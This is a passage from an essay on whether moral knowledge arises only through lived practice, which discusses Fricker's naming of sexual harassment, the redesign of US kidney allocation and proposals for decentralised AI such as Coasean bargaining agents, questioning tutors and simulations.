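These writers make at least three distinct claims. The concepts claim is that practice gives people new concepts and options. The evidence claim is that practice produces evidence for or against moral beliefs. The creation claim is that practice makes the values themselves, so there was nothing to know before people lived by them.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or chooses. They can accept the concepts claim and the evidence claim. Before microscopes, doctors had neither the concept of bacteria nor good evidence for them, but bacteria were still making their patients ill. The creation claim conflicts with realism about a custom, because if living by the custom is what makes it right, there was no earlier fact about whether it was right.

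| Claim | Example | What was already true beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Women compare what happens to them at work and find a name for it | The conduct was wrong |
| Evidence | Emancipation tests a prediction about how freed people will live | Slavery was wrong, though fewer people accepted it |
| Creation | A community lives by a custom, which makes the custom right for its members | Nothing about whether the custom was right |

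Realists can allow that practice creates some obligations. A promise to meet someone creates a duty that did not exist before, but on their view it does so because of a general principle that promises bind, which no particular promise creates. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Practice of Value* (2003) that some goods, such as those of opera or chess, can exist only where a social practice has sustained them. A central body in 1500 could not have known how to value a good opera performance, because there were no operas. This limited form of the creation claim is plausible, but it does not extend easily to cruelty or slavery.

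The creation claim fails as a general reply to centralisation because, if practice makes values, a central body that imposed a practice would make values too. The grandchildren of the people it ruled would live by its decisions and approve of them, and nobody could say that it had decided badly. The same reasoning would vindicate the slave-owning town. A defender might answer that only free practice makes values, but then the importance of freedom must come from something other than practice. Critics of a central body therefore do better to rely on the concepts claim and the evidence claim, which allow that the body could be wrong.

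### Before sexual harassment had a name

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the naming of sexual harassment as a central example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller. Carmita Wood worked in a laboratory at Cornell University, where a professor repeatedly brushed against her and once forced kisses on her in a lift. She began using the stairs and developed pains in her back and neck. After the university refused to transfer her, she left in 1974. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had to say why she had left. She wrote that her reasons were personal, and the authorities rejected her claim.

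Wood took her story to a group of women at Cornell, who found that nearly all of them had similar ones. They held a public meeting in May 1975, and needed a word for the posters. They rejected "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", among others, before somebody suggested "harassment". Fricker argues that the lack of such a word was itself an injustice, because it kept women from understanding and explaining something they badly needed to explain.

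A survey in 1973 could still have collected a lot of information. Women could have said whether a man at work had ever touched them against their wishes, and that they avoided the lift. When the magazine *Redbook* asked its readers about unwanted sexual attention in 1976, about 9,000 women replied, and nearly nine in ten had experienced it at work. The percentage is unreliable because women who had experienced it were more likely to reply, but the replies show that there were many incidents to report.

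The survey would probably have missed what connected those incidents. Without the concept, one woman might have reported a rude boss, another might have reported a flirtation that went wrong, and Wood might have cited personal reasons. The analysts would have put these answers into three categories. Few people would have thought to ask the right question, for the same reason that Gogoll's developers did not think of their cache as a privacy issue.

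An AI system might have noticed that women who left for personal reasons often mentioned the same supervisor, or a lift. But a model trained on the writing of 1973 would also have learned to describe such behaviour as flirting. Researchers could test which tendency is stronger by training a model only on pre-1975 text, giving it several thousand women's accounts of leaving their jobs, and seeing whether it produces anything like the missing concept.

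The case supports the concepts claim and counts against the creation claim. The professor wronged Wood in 1974, and he would have done so even if nobody had ever found a word for it. Fricker may also overstate how little the women understood. The philosopher Rebecca Mason objected in 2011 that Wood knew she was being mistreated, and that the failure to understand lay mostly with everyone else. If Mason is right, more of the knowledge existed before the word did than Fricker suggests, and a patient interviewer who believed what women said could have found it.

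### Who objected to the kidney formula, and when

In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how American doctors, patients and officials rewrote the rules for deciding who receives a kidney from a dead donor. Tessler and colleagues begin their assessment of the Habermas Machine with this case. They say the process took 20 years, though the main redesign ran from 2004 to 2014. Their summary lists the objections together, but the generation thesis depends on when people raised them.

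The old rules relied mainly on how long a patient had been waiting. In 2007, the committee in charge presented a formula that gave weight to how many extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant. In 2011 it suggested matching most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age, but it gave up both ideas.

| Objection | When people raised it |
|---|---|
| The clock started when patients joined the list, so those whom doctors referred late lost out | Before any proposal |
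| Some kidneys likely to last for decades went to patients with only a few years to live | Before any proposal |
| Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys hardly ever received one | Before any proposal |
| Counting extra years of life would move kidneys from older patients to younger ones | In response to the 2007 formula |
| People who had delayed kidney failure by looking after themselves would be older when it came, and would rank lower | In response to the 2007 formula |
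| Matching by age might be illegal discrimination | In response to the 2011 proposal |

Interviewers could have collected the early objections in 2004. The later ones could arise only once there was a proposal, but nobody had to live under it first. Patients could see from a description of the formula that it would penalise someone who had looked after himself. They were applying familiar ideas about fairness to a new option. This fits a later remark by Hayek, cited by Kirzner, that a person discovers what he knows only when he faces a problem that calls for it.

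This favors a central body that uses AI, because a model can draft proposals quickly. The body could use it to write a hundred allocation rules, work out whom each would affect, and survey those people about what was wrong with it. The committee took years to go through a handful. If people need only a concrete proposal to find their objections, AI would greatly reduce the last obstacle for decisions like this one.

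Some knowledge did come only after the new rules took effect in December 2014. The committee had given very high priority to patients whose immune systems would reject nearly every kidney. Their transplants rose sharply in the first year, then fell as hospitals worked through those who had waited longest. Simulations could forecast part of this, but it could be confirmed only after the transplants took place.

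Another serious objection gained force only years later. Doctors had been using an equation that adjusted for race and made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier than they were, which could delay when their waiting time for a transplant began to count. The national transplant network banned the race adjustment in 2022. The adjustment had never been secret, so the ban took so long less because facts were missing than because people with authority failed to see the adjustment as a question of fairness.

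### A central body that watches and learns

If practice produces concepts and evidence, a central body could let people live their lives and then learn from what they do. An AI system could follow thousands of hospitals, schools and families and notice a promising new custom long before any government report described it. The body would always lag behind practice, which matters most when knowledge is useful only briefly. In his 1968 lecture, Hayek pointed out that science looks for general and lasting facts, which have ample time to prove their value, whereas much of what competition reveals is soon out of date. The lesson that harassment is wrong is as useful now as it was in 1975, but what the nurse hears in her patient's voice tonight will not help him if the body learns of it next year.

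The counterargument is that the body would eventually act on what it had learned, and its rulings would end the variety it was learning from. The Cosmos Institute argues that a planner would have to model the same system the plan would destroy. Lavoie compared the problem to science, where coercion would also obstruct the flow of knowledge.

Suppose the staff on five hospital wards raise the subject of dying themselves, while the staff on five others wait until the patient asks. Each ward has ten such patients a year. Unknown to the central body, 70% of patients are glad of the first approach and 60% of the second. After one year, with 50 patients in each group, the worse approach will look better about 15% of the time (if a coin toss settles ties). If the body then imposes the apparent winner on every ward, it will never find out when it has made a mistake.

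Suppose instead that the central body leaves one ward in ten using the other approach. If it chose wrongly, it has about a 98% chance of learning this from the next ten years of new records. If it chose correctly, about one patient a year who would otherwise have been glad will not be. A central body can therefore keep some variety to guard against a wrong choice, with little harm if the choice was right.

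Parliament did something similar without intending to. The law that abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1834 made freed people keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", but it allowed colonies to skip this stage. Antigua did so, and visitors reported that the island remained peaceful. Campaigners used their reports to argue for ending apprenticeship elsewhere, and it ended in 1838.

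But a central body cannot always keep a comparison group. No decent Parliament would have left one island enslaved to check that abolition had been right. The more certain a body is that a practice is wrong, the harder it is to justify letting the practice continue to gather evidence, and the body may be just as certain when it is mistaken. It can also preserve only practices that already exist, and no one had listed the approach the women at Cornell took. If a ward waits for patients to ask because headquarters needs a comparison, its staff may do this badly, since they no longer believe in the practice or try to improve it.

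Lost variety can also be hard to notice. *Markets and Metis* (2024) discusses the political scientist James C. Scott's account of German forestry, in which officials replaced mixed woodland with rows of uniform trees that were easy to count and sell. The early results were impressive, but the officials had removed much of what the forest needed, and it eventually began to die. By then, little remained in the woods from which anyone could work out what had gone wrong.

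The same article points out that markets, as well as central planners, can threaten variety. Scott thought that large markets also made things uniform, and Hayek himself wrote that competition puts people under an "impersonal compulsion" to change their way of life. A village may give up a shared custom because nobody can afford to keep it, even if no official forbids it. So the reply is a strong objection to a body that imposes one rule everywhere, but it does not show that practices would survive without one.

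### Whether anything has to be at stake

A defender of the generation thesis might say that watching and discussing are poor substitutes for choosing, because people learn only when they have something to lose. The Cosmos Institute makes this point with its example of a bank manager. If she misjudges the borrower, her reputation and her business may suffer, and she has to balance obligations that she can't reduce to one number. The Institute argues that this pressure makes her so attentive.

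People appear to choose differently when they believe a choice is real. In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues at Ghent University put students in front of two cages of mice. The students believed that five mice in one cage would receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in the other. No mouse received a shock. About 84% pressed the button, compared with about 66% of a separate group who only said what they would do. Students' answers to standard trolley problems did not predict whether they pressed the button. A central body that relied on answers to hypothetical questions would therefore have mispredicted many of these choices. But the experiment does not show which group chose better, and real consequences can make people panic as well as concentrate.

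Having something at stake does not guarantee that people will notice what matters. McCaffrey (2013) points out difficulties with a strong form of Kirzner's theory, in which the existence of an opportunity directly causes entrepreneurs to discover it. The mother with the marbles is a counterexample, since she had good reason to think of them but did not. For decades before 1975, working women likewise had a strong interest in describing harassment.

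Stakes can also make people worse at judging. Jamaican planters had more to lose from abolition than almost anyone in Britain, which made them less willing to see what was wrong with slavery. Many of the people who signed petitions against the slave trade had never met a slave or owned a share in a plantation. The kind of stake matters, because people harmed by a practice find out when it goes wrong, even if nobody asks them, while those who profit from it may have reason not to find out. A central body with no stake in the practice avoids the planters' bias, but it depends on the people harmed to tell it what is happening.

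### Whether deliberation counts as practice

People can also develop moral knowledge by talking. Wood and the other women found their concept in conversation, and patients found their objections to the kidney formula by reading it and attending meetings. Dewey described deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal in which people try out an action in imagination, where they can still take it back. If a rehearsal can produce new concepts and objections, AI-mediated deliberation might produce them too, and some of the changes of view in the Habermas Machine's groups may have come from new concepts or objections.

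Who takes part in the discussion matters. The women at Cornell could compare experiences they had each lived through, whereas the agents on Habermolt wrote from short profiles and mostly produced similar opinions in similar words. The small size of the Cornell group may also have helped. If the whole university had searched for common ground in 1974, it might have chosen a statement about courtesy in the workplace over one calling the professor's behaviour a serious wrong.

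Deliberation is much less able to supply evidence about results. Britons argued for years about what enslaved people would do once freed, and more discussion could not have settled the question. Even a perfectly fair debate in 1830 would have relied on predictions, many of them from planters. A central body that used only deliberation could therefore gain some of the knowledge the concepts claim describes, but would lack much of what the evidence claim describes.

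### Courts and sciences

Some institutions can bring moral or factual knowledge together, so the generation thesis would be too strong if it implied that none can. A supreme court settles disputed questions for a whole country, although its judges have lived through very few of the situations they rule on. In science, a doctor in Lagos can rely on a drug trial in Oslo without repeating it. Kirzner accepted that every firm is a small island of central planning, and that a deliberate search can solve the knowledge problem within a small enough organisation.

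Leonid Hurwicz, who had studied with Hayek and Mises, made a similar complaint in a comment published alongside Kirzner's article. He wrote that everyone decides without complete information, so ignorance alone does not count against planners in particular. There are also well-developed theories of how to act sensibly under uncertainty. He concluded that the case for the free market over central planning was "not proven".

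Defenders of the thesis can answer that courts and sciences work because they depend on practice. A court normally waits until people have acted and a dispute has arisen, hears both sides, and decides only that case. Later judges can find that a new case is different, and a higher court can overrule the decision. Scientists pool their results after doing the experiments, and no single office chooses every hypothesis they test. A central body that ruled on particular questions after the fact would face much weaker objections than one that tried to work out the answers first. But the comparison also shows that the thesis permits a good deal of central decision-making.

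The thesis is also difficult to test. Hayek admitted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases where it is most useful, because nobody has a list of the facts it missed. He instead compared societies that used competition with societies that did not, and thought history clearly favoured the former. A similar comparison for moral knowledge would need an agreed measure of moral success, which Vaughn said was lacking. Defenders of the thesis can point to Wood and the abolitionists, but without that measure they can't say how many such discoveries a central body would prevent, or how many it would make sooner.

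The evidence claim creates a problem for the long reflection. If humanity spent centuries only discussing its values, it might improve its concepts and find many objections, but it would have little new evidence about how different ways of living turn out. To get that evidence, people would have to try some of those ways of living during the reflection. Even then, some evidence about whether to settle other star systems could come only from settling them, and by then it might be too late to go back.

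## AI in the hands of many instead of one central body

Someone can accept everything Hayek said about planners and still expect a lot from AI. If people learn what matters by making their own choices, AI could help them choose better and learn from one another faster, while leaving the decisions to them. This approach avoids the four obstacles because it doesn't require bringing everyone's moral knowledge into one place. Its supporters still have to show that people deciding for themselves would do better with AI than they do now, and that the arrangement wouldn't create a new central body without people noticing.

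### Bargaining over a neighbour's drums

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks AI could make bargaining cheap and easy enough. Each person would have an AI agent that learned their preferences through conversation and bargained for them all day. In one of his examples, a delivery truck either pays a "clean air fee" to enter a street where a child with asthma lives or takes another route.

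Suppose a drummer practises at home for an hour each afternoon while the night nurse next door sleeps. He could hire a rehearsal room for £12, so practising at home is worth £12 to him. An hour of quiet is worth £20 to her. If the law lets him make noise, her agent can offer his agent an amount in between, say £16, and he goes to the rehearsal room with £4 left over. If the law gives her a right to quiet, he would have to pay her at least £20 to play at home, so he hires the room. She gets her sleep either way, and the law affects only who pays.

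Without agents, this deal may never happen, because it is worth only £8 to the two of them together. If haggling and keeping track of her shifts cost them £10 in time and embarrassment, neither will bother. Agents could do both for pennies, every day. The drummer could then pay her £8 to play at home on her days off, when she would give up the quiet for £5.

The drummer and his neighbour exchange only a price and a time, so the drummer need not learn that his neighbour works nights, just as Hayek's manufacturers did not need to know why tin had become scarce. Krier's proposal would therefore create prices for some moral disputes that have never had them.

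But a price leaves out the reason behind it, which may be what the drummer most needed to know. If he heard that his neighbour gives injections at three in the morning, he might move his practice without being paid. Payment can also change what people think they owe each other. In 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that after six day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Perhaps parents had come to see the extra time as something they could buy.

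Bargaining is harder when many people have to agree. A developer who needs the consent of every household on a street can expect somebody to hold out for a very high price. Krier suggests that each household privately enter the lowest sum it would accept, and that software turn these into a single offer at a common price. The household with the highest minimum could still gain by exaggerating, although Krier argues that nobody would. If three households would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, the common price has to be at least £30,000, and the third household can raise it by claiming £40,000, at the risk of losing the sale. Krier also proposes taxing people on the price they claim. That would discourage bluffing, but people who are honestly attached to their homes would also pay more tax.

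### Questions instead of nudges

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus wants AI to improve people's judgement without steering it. He is responding to the idea of the "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out.

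Koralus worries about AI systems that nudge people in every part of their lives. Each nudge relies on its designer's assumptions about how the world works, and people whose choices are always framed by those assumptions have fewer chances to discover errors in them. Personalised nudges are also hard to challenge. If only some shoppers see a warning about sugar, shoppers as a group have no shared experience to complain about.

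Koralus would model AI on a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that students have faced the main questions about a subject but lets them find their own answers. He calls the aim erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek for "questioning"). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if they would keep it whichever relevant question came up. For example, someone in a hurry who orders fish from a good restaurant nearby has made such a judgement if she would have ordered the same after an hour's thought. A banner advertising the most popular dish could lead her to a choice that she would change on reflection. Koralus expects communities to build up sets of questions worth asking about a subject, which their members' AI systems could share with permission.

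Under this proposal, people share questions and can keep the answers to themselves. That would help the software developer whose cache kept deleted data, because her AI system could pass on to her a question that privacy lawyers already know to ask. The question that the women at Cornell learned to ask about their workplace could also have reached other workplaces within weeks.

Questions can steer people too. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and says the system must itself seek the truth, which a user can't easily check. A bigger difficulty is that equilibrium depends on which questions count as relevant, and users would choose the communities whose questions they face. A Jamaican planter in 1830 could have joined a community of planters and answered all its questions without changing any of his opinions. The best remedy seems to be for designers to require every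 user to hear questions from the people their choices affect, but the designers would then be making a moral decision on users' behalf.

Nobody has properly tested the proposed design. Koralus cites a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues as an early sign that it is feasible. In that study, conversations with an AI system lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The system had instructions to persuade people and used counter-evidence, so the study shows that AI can change minds, but not that it can do so by asking questions.

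### Paying for benefit delivered

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman, two of the researchers behind the moral graph, argue in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025) that businesses charge for hours or subscriptions because these are easier to measure than whether customers are better off. They propose an AI intermediary that would act for many customers at once, interview them about what they want, and pay suppliers according to how well they provided it. Airlines already pay for some maintenance by results, based on the hours an aircraft can fly.

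Their main example is car repair. The intermediary groups drivers with similar needs, and garages bid for each group by quoting a lowest and a highest price. Months later, the intermediary uses interviews and data about the cars to judge how things turned out. The simplest rule would be

payment = lowest price + b × (highest price − lowest price),

where b is the benefit delivered, from 0 to 1. A garage that quotes £200 to £500 then earns more than one that quotes £330 to £370 whenever b is above 0.5. Only a garage that expects to do good work will choose the wider range, so its quote reveals something that customers could not have judged for themselves.

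The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody has to define b. Customers can say what they care about, but the software has to turn their answers into criteria that most people would never inspect. If several intermediaries competed, people would have to choose between rival theories of their own good. As safeguards, Klingefjord and Edelman propose that intermediaries be audited non-profits that compete for users and assess outcomes openly. They could add that people already choose between such theories when they pick a school or a therapist.

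This reply is good enough for car repair, because drivers mostly agree about what a working car is. It is less convincing for the markets that Klingefjord and Edelman most want to change, such as those for AI assistants and social life. They planned to start with a trial in which an intermediary would arrange social events for 200 people, and in August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute was seeking testers for a related app.

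A product can also change the standard by which its users judge it. Someone who spends every evening with an AI companion might come to expect less of friendship and report that she is thriving. An intermediary that used her new standard would pay the company in full. But if it always used people's old standards, it would be unfair to good teachers, who also change what their pupils want.

### Comparing rules between communities

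Krier also draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who documented how communities manage fisheries and forests under their own rules. AI could help such communities learn from each other. Before voting on Mill Lane, the council could have an AI system read the minutes and complaints from every town that had closed a street for the school run.

Suppose one closure in ten cuts somebody off from a service they need. The council has no experience of this, but if 30 other towns have each made one closure, the chance that at least one of them has had the problem is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. Complaints from that town would give the council a reason to ask who depends on Mill Lane, and the minibus driver could tell them. The council could then consider a fact that was too rare to win a vote, without anyone having to agree on a statement or submit to a central ruling.

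Finding out which rule works best is harder, because towns choose their own rules. Towns that close streets may already have had better buses. Towns that have already decided to close streets could draw lots for when to start, so that the late starters serve as a comparison.

Sharing every result immediately can be a mistake. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods. Groups whose members all saw one another's results settled sooner, but more often on the worse method, because a few unlucky early results could lead everyone to abandon the better one. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues later found that this happens only when the problem is difficult. Comparing ways of life is usually difficult, so communities might learn more if each kept its own rule for a while before copying a neighbour.

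### Rehearsing a rule in simulation

Another option is to test a rule on simulated people first. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets planners intervene in a simulated crowd and compare how events might unfold. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), describes working with emergency planners who at first distrusted the simulations but later used them to revise volunteer training and evacuation procedures. Early versions were useful partly because they drew out tacit knowledge, even though the simulations didn't forecast anything. A planner who watches a simulated crowd leave by the wrong gate may be able to explain what is wrong, even if she could not have described a normal crowd beforehand.

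Forecasting how people will respond is harder. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026) used surveys of Dutch social-housing tenants to simulate how tenants would respond to renovation policies, and found that accuracy varied between types of response. According to *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025), simulated people mind losses less than real people do. A simulated nurse might therefore accept too little in exchange for her quiet, and the simulation would predict more deals than real residents would make.

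In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that nobody can check a simulation against policies that were never enacted. They set three conditions for using simulations in important decisions.

- Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral finding, because the historical data behind it may reflect past discrimination. They should check it against what members of the group report.
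- The people whom a simulation represents should help to choose its scenarios, assumptions and measures of success before anyone builds it, and should be able to contest the results.
- A named person or body should answer for each important choice, and whoever commissions a simulation should not control the checks on it.

The second condition matters most here. A council that simulates the effect of a closure on journey times may never discuss who ought to put up with the delays. Luo and colleagues warn that simulations can turn political questions into technical ones in this way, and so shift authority to the people who build the models. A simulation can also serve opposite purposes. For example, one that predicts how immigrants respond to government policy could help officials design better services or plan deportations.

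Even a simulation that met all three conditions could miss a change in people's values. Before Stockholm's congestion charge trial in 2006, traffic models predicted the fall in traffic fairly well. Most residents opposed the charge beforehand, but after about seven months a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep it, and support continued to grow. Many may have changed their minds simply because they learned that it worked. But if others had come to care more about quiet streets and less about driving, a simulation based on their old values could not have shown that change.

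Programmers could include a rule for how values change, but the result would depend on the rule. Suppose 35% of residents support a charge at first. If 1% of the remaining opponents change their minds each month, support reaches 42% after a year. If 4% do, it reaches 60%. Nobody can know which rate is right until residents have lived with the charge, so the simulation cannot predict whether they will want to keep it. It can still show them consequences they would object to now.

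### People without money or a voice

Krier concedes that bargaining favours the rich. In the drummer example, the nurse could afford to pay for quiet. Suppose instead that she can spare only £8 but would still refuse to give up a right to quiet for less than £20.

| | Drummer has a right to make noise | Nurse has a right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse can pay up to £20 | Quiet, and she pays about £16 | Quiet, and he hires a room for £12 |
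| Nurse can pay up to £8 | Drumming, and nobody pays | Quiet, and he hires a room for £12 |

Whether a poor nurse sleeps depends on the law. Even a right to quiet may not protect her, because she might sell it for £10 when the rent is due. Krier gives a similar example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash.

His replies include vouchers that would give everyone a capable agent, and a second kind of negotiation, with equal votes, for matters such as the character of a neighbourhood. A voucher would help the nurse bargain, but she would still have only £8 to bargain with. Equal votes don't reflect how much people care, so households too far away to hear the drums could outvote her. The best protection is deciding who starts with which rights, which he leaves to democratic politics. A law giving people a right to sleep, perhaps one they could not sell,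 would protect her better than any agent.

Differences between agents would also matter. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. In some rounds, the company randomly assigned people either a stronger or a weaker model. The median price was $12, and for the same item, sellers with the stronger model got $2.68 more on average and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. People rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred their round with the weaker one. This small trial with volunteers suggests that people may not notice when their agent serves them badly.

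Some people cannot bargain at all. The nurse's patients have an interest in how well she sleeps but no part in her deal with the drummer. Courts already appoint guardians for children and for adults who cannot speak for themselves, and AI agents could do some of that work. But an agent for someone who will be born in 2150 would have nobody to interview, so whoever wrote its instructions would be deciding what future people want.

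### Questions that need one answer

Communities cannot settle every question separately. The United States tried leaving slavery to each state, but enslaved people escaped across the borders, and in 1850 Congress required people in free states to help return them. Other questions concern something everyone shares. If one country cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, its neighbours could not keep the old climate.

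Krier accepts part of this. Agents cannot bargain with someone who intends to release a deadly virus, so he thinks the state must forbid such acts. He also thinks it must enforce contracts and basic rights. He wants a smaller state that guarantees the framework within which people bargain.

The best reply to the general objection is that questions needing a common answer tend to be matters of principle, like the ban on torture, where Hayek's argument is weakest. This reply is persuasive for prohibitions almost everybody accepts, but not for disputes about who has rights. People who disagree about abortion or the treatment of animals often disagree about whether the foetus or the animal counts as an affected party. Bargaining can't settle that, because we have to identify the parties before it starts.

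### A few models behind many agents

A million separate agents could also all be copies of one model. Suppose a million people each have a neighbour who drums and would pay £12 to keep drumming. Quiet is worth between nothing and £24 to each person, with every amount equally likely. Accurate agents would arrange quiet in half the cases. If every agent used a model that overestimated the value of quiet by 10%, they would arrange it in about 54.5% of cases, and some 45,000 disputes would end differently. No council would have voted for this, and each household would see only its own deal, which would look reasonable. The company that controls the model could also change the outcome everywhere with one update.

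Hidden central control might be worse than an official central body, because people can at least argue with a body they know about. Koralus adds that when many systems share their training data, anyone who learns to exploit one may be able to exploit the rest. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that powerful AI will favour central control, the companies that provide the agents are an obvious place for that control to develop. The abstract of *The Coasean Singularity?* suggests that much depends on whether agents work inside one company's platform or across several.

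Krier expects many agents to be based on a few common models, but thinks people will adapt them to different uses and abandon those that serve them badly. Participants in Anthropic's trial did not notice when they had the worse agent, so it is doubtful that competition would be enough. The similar opinions of the agents on Habermolt suggest that adapting a model may not remove its tendencies either.

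A better reply is that people can check for a hidden centre. Auditors could give the same disputes to models from several companies and publish how the results differed. Koralus wants users to own their systems and to store their questions separately from the model, so they could change models without starting again. Both measures would help against one company's bias, but they would do little about an error that every company's model had learned from the same text, because the models would all agree.

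### What a long reflection would still have to settle

A long reflection that followed this pattern would let communities live by different rules, bargain over their effects on each other and compare the results, so no single body would have to discover how everyone should live. It would still need common decisions about who counts as a party, which rights people start with, and which matters they can settle by payment, which by vote, and which not at all. Someone would also have to guarantee that people could leave a community whose rules they rejected.

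Even a society that wanted to decide everything by bargaining would first have to design and agree on the rules of bargaining. Imas and Krishnan gave AI agents goods to trade and found that with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half the barter deals succeeded. Letting the agents issue IOUs did not help much, and the IOUs never came to be used as money. The agents knew a great deal about markets but did not create one, and trade succeeded every time only when the experimenters set up an exchange with money.

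The hardest decisions to make collectively are about irreversible steps. If one community sent settlers to another star system, it could commit everyone's descendants to sharing the galaxy with whatever society the settlers founded, and nobody could call them back. If every community could veto such a mission, the most cautious one would decide for the rest, but without any vetoes the most impatient one would. A body that could only tell communities to wait would need much less moral knowledge than one that told them how to live. But it would have to watch everyone capable of launching a mission and be strong enough to stop them, and it might use that power for more than delaying missions.
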